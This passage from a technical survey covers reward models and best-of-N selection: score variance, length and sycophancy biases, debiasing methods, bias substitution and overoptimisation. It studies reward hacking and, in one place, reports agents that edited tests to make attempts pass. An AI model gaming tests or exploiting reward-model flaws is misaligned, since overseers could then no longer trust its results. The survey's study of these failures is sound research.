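where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes it, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the generator's average score. The push depends on how far apart the scores are and on how often the generator writes each output. Pairwise accuracy measures neither. Training also changes the generator, so the reward model has to score outputs that become less and less like those in any test.

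### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow. Suppose that scores must lie between −1 and 1, and that a generator writes one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the generator writes it | Accurate scores | Less accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
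| Best | 50% | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 49% | 0.49 | −1.0 |
| Worst | 1% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The accurate scores put all three answers in the right order, but they barely distinguish the two that the generator usually writes. Their variance is 0.02, and their push towards the best answer is 0.012. The less accurate scores reverse the middle and worst answers, but their variance is 1.00 and their push towards the best answer is 40 times as strong. Scaling up the accurate scores wouldn't fix this, because the lowest one is already at the minimum allowed.

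Best-of-N never does worse with the accurate scores than with the less accurate ones. With either set, it picks the best answer whenever that answer is available. When only the other two are available, it picks the worst answer if it uses the less accurate scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Their main theorem says that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

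$$\bigl(\text{average variance of the scores}\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance is measured on the generator's outputs before training, so no single reward model is best for every generator. A reward model may separate the answers that one generator tends to write but give nearly equal scores to everything another writes.

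To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter generator with several reward models, treating the scores from a stronger reward model as the true ones. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The generator trained on these compressed scores improved more slowly than those trained on reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of its outputs correctly.

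After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true value had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores, −0.28 with its accuracy on the generator's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, and accuracy's low correlation is partly due to including the compressed one.

The advantage of widely spread scores was also temporary. For the first few training passes, some imperfect reward models improved the generator faster than the true scores did. Accuracy matters more the longer training lasts, because improvement under imperfect scores levelled off sooner than under true scores and could reverse.

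High variance doesn't make up for rewarding the wrong things. In another experiment, several generators were trained separately with each of four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every generator. Its own scores also rose the most, but true value did not rise to match. The best reward model differed between generators and wasn't always the most accurate.

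These results may explain the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. A reward model with a different origin from the generator may separate the answers in a test well but fail to separate the generator's answers, or put them in the wrong order. Malik and colleagues didn't measure the spread of scores in those runs, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

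Ordinary accuracy counts every reversed pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of analysis to work out how different errors affect training. In this analysis, the average score is the generator's average before training begins.

| Error in the score | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the generator may learn to write the bad output |
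| A bad output that the generator writes often gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output gets the wrong score, but one below average | Harmless, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the generator almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless |
| A middling output that the generator writes much more often than the best one gets a low score | Helpful: training can go straight to the best output |

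An example illustrates the surprising result in the last row. Suppose a generator writes the best answer 1% of the time, a middling answer 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad answers 1% of the time. Their true values are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. With accurate scores, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its value and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the middling one. The middling answer gains so quickly that the best answer's probability falls at first. Once the generator writes the middling answer almost every time, it rarely produces the best answer and so rarely learns from it.

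Now suppose the scoring model wrongly gives the middling answer −1. The average drops to −0.98, the push on the best answer is 0.020, and the push on the middling answer is slightly negative, so only the best answer gains. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved this way can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

The same error would hurt best-of-N selection. Four candidates from this generator have a 57% chance of including the middling answer but not the best one. In that case, accurate scores would select the middling answer, but the mistaken scores would tie it with the bad answers, so the choice would be random.

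The proof assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on another. If the middling and best answers have a lot in common, practising the first may help with the second and make stalling less of a problem. Stalling can be worse if learning one hinders the other.

Shang and colleagues found the effect in practice when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two writing constraints at once. One scheme gave half a point for each constraint the model satisfied, and the other gave a point only if it satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with all-or-nothing scoring. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to with all-or-nothing scoring.

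They also used the classification to adjust the accuracy measure, so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if every rejected answer scores below the generator's average. Suppose that average is 0.5 and the preferred answer scores 0.1. If the rejected answer scores 0.3, the ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the adjusted measure, because training would push the generator away from both answers. If the rejected answer scores 0.8, the ranking is an error under both measures.

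To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four generators with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true value better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting errors by how often the generator would write the answers didn't consistently help. A developer choosing a reward model for training would probably learn more from short trial runs with the actual generator, as long as they measure the results with something other than the reward model.

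## What do scoring models reward besides quality?

The comparisons that train a scoring model record which answer people chose, but usually not why. Any feature that is more common in the chosen answers, such as greater length or a confident tone, helps the model predict those choices. The model then gives answers higher scores for having that feature, even when it doesn't make them better.

### How a side feature earns score

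Suppose that people always choose the more complete of two answers, and that the more complete answer is also the longer one in 70% of the training comparisons. The scoring model can measure length exactly, but it can tell which answer is more complete only 75% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to length, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss give each clue a value equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

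$$\text{looks more complete: }\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=1.10\qquad\text{is longer: }\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}=0.85$$

When length and apparent completeness favour the same answer, it scores 1.95 points higher, which implies an 88% chance that people prefer it. When they conflict, the answer that looks more complete scores only 0.25 points higher, which implies a 56% chance. Using length as well as apparent completeness lowers the average loss from 0.56 to 0.50, so training encourages the scoring model to use length. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't prevent this, because length helps predict which answer people prefer in them.

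A padded copy of an answer scores 0.85 points higher than the original without being any more complete. If the scoring model could identify the more complete answer only 65% of the time, as it might in a difficult subject, completeness would add only 0.62 points. The longer answer would then always win, even when the shorter one was more complete.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change colour. One is short and correct, while the other has bold text and several long paragraphs, and attributes the colour to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a public reward model, scored the wrong answer slightly higher (−3.03) than the correct one (−3.05).

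### Length, doubt and agreement

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured such preferences in five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose researchers built RewardBench 2. The fifth was a 2023 model based on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the Stanford team had a small language model solve school arithmetic problems many times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, both usually under 200 words, and had the same model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with both versions of the correct one. The table gives these results first, followed by two tests on multiple-choice questions:

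| Reward model | Picks the right answer when it is concise | Picks the right answer when it is padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer expresses doubt | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
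| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The oldest model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one once it was much longer. The four newer models preferred shorter solutions, and padding the correct one made them more likely to choose the wrong one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The small model that did the padding may also have added mistakes, which would explain some of the drop in accuracy.

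The reversal doesn't hold for open-ended prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, all three Skywork models still scored longer ones slightly higher, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13.

The test of stated uncertainty presented each answer either as a plain statement or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding doubt to the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Even on arithmetic questions they got wrong, the four newer models preferred the confident version of the right answer at least 99% of the time. The penalty for doubt was therefore not limited to answers they could identify as right, where it would be reasonable.

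The agreement test used only questions on which the reward model had picked the right answer unaided. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave that answer the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model's rate probably reflects instability as well as deference, since it also switched away from the right answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested that answer.

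### Resemblance to particular generators

Scores also vary with how much an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by taking the length-adjusted probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer and subtracting the median for the other nine. An answer counts as Qwen-like if Qwen assigns it an unusually high probability compared with the other models. The researchers correlated these measurements for 4,800 answers with the reward models' scores.

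The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest corresponds to about 14% of the variance in score rankings.

The study did not hold quality constant, so Qwen-like answers may have been better. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because reward models scored the same resemblance differently. Resemblance to a small Llama 2 model correlated at 0.16 with the DeBERTa model's scores and at −0.21 with those of the Llama-based Skywork model. Reward models also didn't always give the largest advantage to answers resembling their own model family. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model's scores rose more with resemblance to Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with resemblance to Qwen3 8B (0.06), the model it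 was built on.

When one generator writes all the candidates, they share most of its style, so a bonus for that style has little effect on which one the scoring model picks. The bonus matters more when the candidates come from different generators. Suppose generators A and B are equally good, their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and A's style adds 0.3 to its scores. Given one answer from each, the scoring model picks A's 58% of the time instead of 50%. But if a developer compares their average scores over 1,000 prompts, the difference has a standard error of only 0.045. The bonus is almost seven times that, so A will almost certainly rank first.

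### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, called its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and found that they retained some of their base models' biases after this retraining.

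The study used scoring models to rate single words as complete answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The prompt had 54 variants, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already classified some of the words as expressing agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), and others as expressing communion, meaning relationships with people ("love", "friends").

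The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving familiar words higher scores. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

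To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the base models themselves gave to the words. They found the same difference, both in the chat versions and in the versions before any chat training. They then compared the two families' full vocabularies with the measure

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a Gemma model gives a word and $q$ is the probability that a Llama model gives it. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the measure is 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever write, since these can have enormous probability ratios. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the highest-ranked word was "Freedom" and the lowest was "Love". "Freedom" came out above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they tried.

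The ten public reward models differed in their training data as well as their base models. To separate these effects, the researchers trained their own reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. Changing the source of the comparisons had little effect on the gap, but using more of them narrowed it, and about 100,000 were enough to narrow it substantially. A reward model built on Qwen, which favours communion even more than Gemma does, still differed from both after the same amount of training.

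These experiments used small base models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the main evidence comes from one-word answers. Full-length answers usually differ in many other ways, so the effect on ordinary choices is probably smaller. It should matter most for questions of advice or opinion, where several answers are equally correct and differ mainly in the values they express.

### Removing a direction from the activations

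A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a bias from these numbers without retraining the model. For length, they averaged the activations for padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise solutions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then removed the part of each answer's activations $h$ that lies along it:

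$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose there are only two activations, the direction $p$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the score is the sum of the activations. A concise answer with activations (2, 1) scores 3.0, and its padded copy with activations (2.6, 1.8) scores 4.4. Removing the component along $p$ leaves both answers with activations (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0.2. This removal also discards any useful information along $p$.

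On the padded arithmetic solutions, the removal raised the Ai2 model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5%, so length accounts for most of its earlier drop. Applying the same method to expressions of doubt cut the average accuracy penalty from 22.6 points to almost nothing. It also made the reward models' preference for confident answers depend more on whether they got the question right. On MMLU questions that the Llama-based Skywork model got right, it preferred the confident version of the right answer 65% of the time after the removal, compared with 34% on questions it got wrong. Both figures had been about 99% before. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points.

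Removing the length direction improved actual selection only slightly. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each arithmetic problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by 0.2 points or less, probably because 64 ordinary solutions differ much less in length than the padded and concise ones.

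The method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with users. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, on a varied set of reasoning tasks, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced the model's acceptance of right suggestions on questions it had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Ai2 model on arithmetic, the method increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. The activations apparently don't separate deferring to a mistaken user from learning from a correct one. Fein and colleagues argue that the method can't correct style preferences either, because these have several sources that vary with the prompt.

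### Correcting the score afterwards

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from the finished score. Shinoda and colleagues used 0.001 points per character, or one point per 1,000 characters. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the typical score at each length and subtract that. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons (individual activations) that track length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt, and sets those neurons to their median values.

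They compared all three on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons and the plainer style in hard ones. These are the results for FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Typical score at each length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons set to their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

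The second method turned a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones and left overall accuracy unchanged. Editing neurons avoided this trade-off for FsfairX mainly because it changed very little. Editing 11 times as many neurons in another reward model raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 1.9 points and lowered accuracy on easy ones by 0.5 points.

Subtracting the typical score has another weakness when choosing among answers to one prompt, because the overall correlation between length and score partly reflects differences between prompts. On open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues' method cut the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On the arithmetic problems with 64 candidates, the method lowered the Ai2 model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

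A newer method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), is meant to choose the corrections that suit each dataset. It has separate corrections for features such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery. Each correction changes only the weights that turn the final activations into a score. For a new dataset, it checks which features the scores depend on most and applies up to four corrections, without needing labels that show which answers are better.

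Liu and colleagues' corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. Models score well on these tests by resisting superficial features, so the tests are less likely to reveal overcorrection, although the team limited how much each correction could reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The corrections also helped in reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter generator trained with the corrected scores wrote answers averaging 285 words instead of 331, and a judge rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. A second generator's answers became shorter and less flattering, while their quality stayed the same.

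All of these corrections work only on features that someone has named in advance. They can't remove a preference that nobody has noticed.

### Rubrics with fixed signs

Another approach is to build the score from parts that people can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. A language model grades an answer on each relevant criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the grades. In their experiments, they used 89 of the criteria and fitted the weights to rankings by language models instructed to follow the constitution.

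The constitution discourages sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but the weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded it. This preference was visible because a single weight had the wrong sign. In an ordinary reward model, it would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and sycophancy a weight of 0.2. An honest answer graded 4 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy scores 3.2. A flattering answer graded 3 and 5 scores 3.4 and wins. If the developer requires the weight on sycophancy to be zero or negative, the flattering answer scores at most 2.4. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a version that restricted the sign of the weight in this way for nearly all the criteria, so the rankings determined how much each criterion mattered but not whether it counted for or against an answer.

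They also penalised sycophancy more heavily, used the resulting scores to choose training answers, and trained three generators on those answers. The generators' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for persuasive arguments, a type of text absent from the training data. Some dependence remained, partly because of grading errors.

A rubric can also prevent a reward model from learning a bias that the rubric's criteria can't express. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed them on to a generator that recommended jobs, while the rubric-based ones mostly didn't. The rubric has a criterion for whether a response treats people differently by gender, but none for which gender should benefit.

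Fixing a feature's sign works if the feature is always good or always bad, but length is neither, since a longer answer can be more complete or just padded. Grading dozens of criteria for every candidate also takes a lot of computation, and behaviour that the rubric leaves out remains uncontrolled. The experiments selected answers from fixed sets, so they don't show how well the rubric would work in reinforcement learning, where a generator can keep adapting to the rubric's gaps.

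### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from the scores changes which answers score highest, and those answers may have more of some other unwanted feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

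| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the generator more confident and less accurate, though scores on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already give it lower scores, so a length penalty discourages it further. Some of the lost accuracy may come from shorter answers leaving less room for working out the solution.

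Best-of-N can shift in the same way even when the features are unrelated. Suppose a score adds up quality, 0.8 times length and 0.5 times confidence, where all three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the best of 16 candidates lies above average on each, in standard deviations:

| Score | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
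| With the length term removed | 1.58 | 0 | 0.79 |

Removing the effect of length from the score improves the quality of the chosen answer, but it also makes the answer more confident, because confidence then accounts for a larger share of the differences in score. Users benefit only if the gain in quality outweighs the harm from the extra confidence.

Links between features can make the shift stronger. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts for which other users had blamed the writer. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour responses that support the writer undeservedly. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

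Substitution isn't inevitable. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the weight on political arguments barely affected how harmful their generators' answers were. But they tested only some possible side effects, and a generator has fewer ways to exploit the score when answers are selected from fixed sets.

A standard test of the scoring model can't distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is true of any measure based only on a fixed set of test answers, even if the developer knows the true value of every answer. Training moves the generator's answers away from that set. In their proof, the same correction produces identical test results for four generators, but training with it improves one, improves another while introducing a new bias, and fails to improve the other two.

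One paper reviewed 30 published corrections to scoring models and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which correcting one bias causes another to grow. Twelve came with evidence that true value improved after selection or training, but too few other features were tracked to tell whether another bias had grown. The paper recommends that developers run best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected scoring model, using at least two generators from different families. They should then measure true value, length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected scores.

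## Why can choosing from more candidates make the result worse?

Drawing more candidates can bring diminishing returns, where the chosen output improves by smaller and smaller amounts and most of the extra computation is wasted. It can also make the chosen output worse, even though the output's score keeps rising. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation or reward hacking, and link it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

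### Harmless noise and harmful errors

Independent normal noise in the scores causes diminishing returns and reduces the gain from best-of-N, but it can't reverse that gain. Although the winner's curse makes the chosen output look better than it is, a higher score still means a higher expected true value, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

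The result is different if the scoring model badly overrates a few outputs. Take the earlier example, where score and true value had a correlation of 0.6, and suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the scoring model mistakes for excellence. Its true value is 2 standard deviations below average, but its score is higher than that of any ordinary output. Best-of-N then returns a flawed output whenever the candidates include one. The last two columns are in standard deviations above the average ordinary output:

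| Candidates | Chance of including a flawed output | True value of the winner if there were no flawed outputs | Actual true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.70 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 1.95 | −0.58 |

The third column shows diminishing returns and the fourth shows overoptimisation. A standard accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because only about 2 in 1,000 random pairs would contain a flawed output.

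Choosing from more candidates can also make the result worse when scores are normally distributed, if the scoring errors depend on whether an answer is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. For example, suppose half of a generator's answers are right. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among 16 candidates, the highest-scoring of eight right answers averages 2.42, and the highest-scoring of eight wrong ones averages 2.14. Among 256 candidates, the averages are 3.59 and 3.89, so the chosen answer is usually wrong.

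The paper derives a warning sign of this from the scores alone, and a system could use that sign to decide when to stop drawing candidates. The method is designed for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and it may not work when wrong answers score higher on average.

### The first measurements of the decline

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold scoring model, meaning they treated its scores as true value. They labelled pairs of outputs by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller scoring models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used the smaller models for best-of-N and recorded the gold scores of the winners.

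The gold scores first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-N closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the scoring model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, when $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000.

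Larger scoring models had a lower $\beta$, which makes the peak gain higher and means it comes after more candidates. For example, with $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.80 when the KL divergence is 4 (about 150 candidates). If $\beta$ falls to 0.15, the gain peaks at 1.07 when the KL divergence is 7.1 (about 3,300 candidates).

Training the scoring model on more data also helped, although scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The safe amount of selection therefore seems to depend mainly on the scoring model.

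Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those the scoring model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a scoring model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where extra length helps.

The experiment measures how far a small scoring model departs from a large one, but not how far the large model's preferences may differ from what people want.

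### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They proved that the gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true value, $K$ is the KL budget (the largest divergence that selection may cause), $M$ is the number of training comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder can't raise this limit, and only more data can.

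The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. For the KL budget, it starts from a generator that picks responses without regard to their value, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality shows that any rule within a divergence of $K$ from this generator gains at most

$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The expression is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For 16 candidates, $K$ is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.77 that a perfect scoring model would achieve.

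The data limits the gain because $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses. The data contains no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, an average of at most $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about $2pM$ normal draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

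With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, this limit is 4.17 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises it only to 4.33.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a well-designed set of comparisons can achieve a gain that grows at nearly the same rate. Their design compares every pair within a small group of responses, which replaces the logarithm with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$. In the example, the two logarithms are 8.7 and 2.05, which correspond to about 16,000 and 20 candidates. Because these numbers are so far apart, the theory is a poor guide to the right N for a particular product, but it gives a rough idea of how N should grow. With 100 times as many comparisons, a developer could use 10 to 100 times as many candidates.

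The proof assumes that the values of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones. Real scoring models do learn from similarities, so the experimental test is important. In this test, a generator produced 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold scoring model, compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained scoring models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tried different values of N, up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and recorded each scoring model's highest average gain.

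That peak gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest scoring model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Using $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the square-root form fitted significantly better for the two larger models. When the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, and the two forms were again hard to tell apart for the smallest model. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but it is less conclusive about the exact formula.

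Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The bound levels off but never falls, because it describes the best possible use of the data. Results get worse when a real scoring model gives high scores that its training data doesn't justify.

### A decline on school arithmetic

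In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a public reward model called OASST to choose among a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the accuracy of the answers OASST chose fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

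Some systems show no sign of the problem, at least with few candidates. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that consider several options at each turn, with a second model choosing between them. A judge examined the 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests and found cheating, such as editing the tests, in only 17. Nine of these occurred with four options per turn and four with eight. This is good evidence that the higher pass rates were genuine, but the study used far fewer candidates than the hundreds that caused the decline in arithmetic.

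### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues' remedy, called caution, lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the generator. It assumes that a reward model is more reliable on familiar kinds of response. The method has three steps:

1. The generator answers a set of training prompts, which need no labels.
2. A small network, the predictor, reads these responses and learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations.
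3. When the system chooses among new candidates, it measures the predictor's error on each one and subtracts a penalty from its score.

The predictor makes larger errors on responses unlike those it trained on. If $P$ is the predictor's output and $T$ is the reward model's actual activations, the adjusted score is

$$r-\lambda\,\lVert P-T\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose response A scores 2.0 with a squared error of 3.0, and response B scores 1.2 with a squared error of 0.5. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, A's adjusted score is 0.50 and B's is 0.95, so B wins.

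The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. The predictor had trained only on GSM8K prompts, so the other two tests were new to it.

| Selection method | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best N | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
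| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it picked the most familiar response without using the reward model's scores. Those scores made the choice worse, so a developer would have done better to replace the reward model than to correct it.

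Some of the improvement may come from the penalty acting as a format check, because responses in the requested format are more familiar to the predictor. For one problem, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required answer format. The penalty moved it from 1st place to 996th. The penalty could also keep a correct solution from being chosen because its approach is unusual.

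The predictor needs to be accurate, but only up to a point. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because they were also accurate on unusual responses. Training the predictor to reproduce a random network's output instead of the reward model's activations lowered accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%, with the same penalty strength.

### Softer selection

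A system can also avoid relying entirely on the top score. In soft best-of-N, it picks candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

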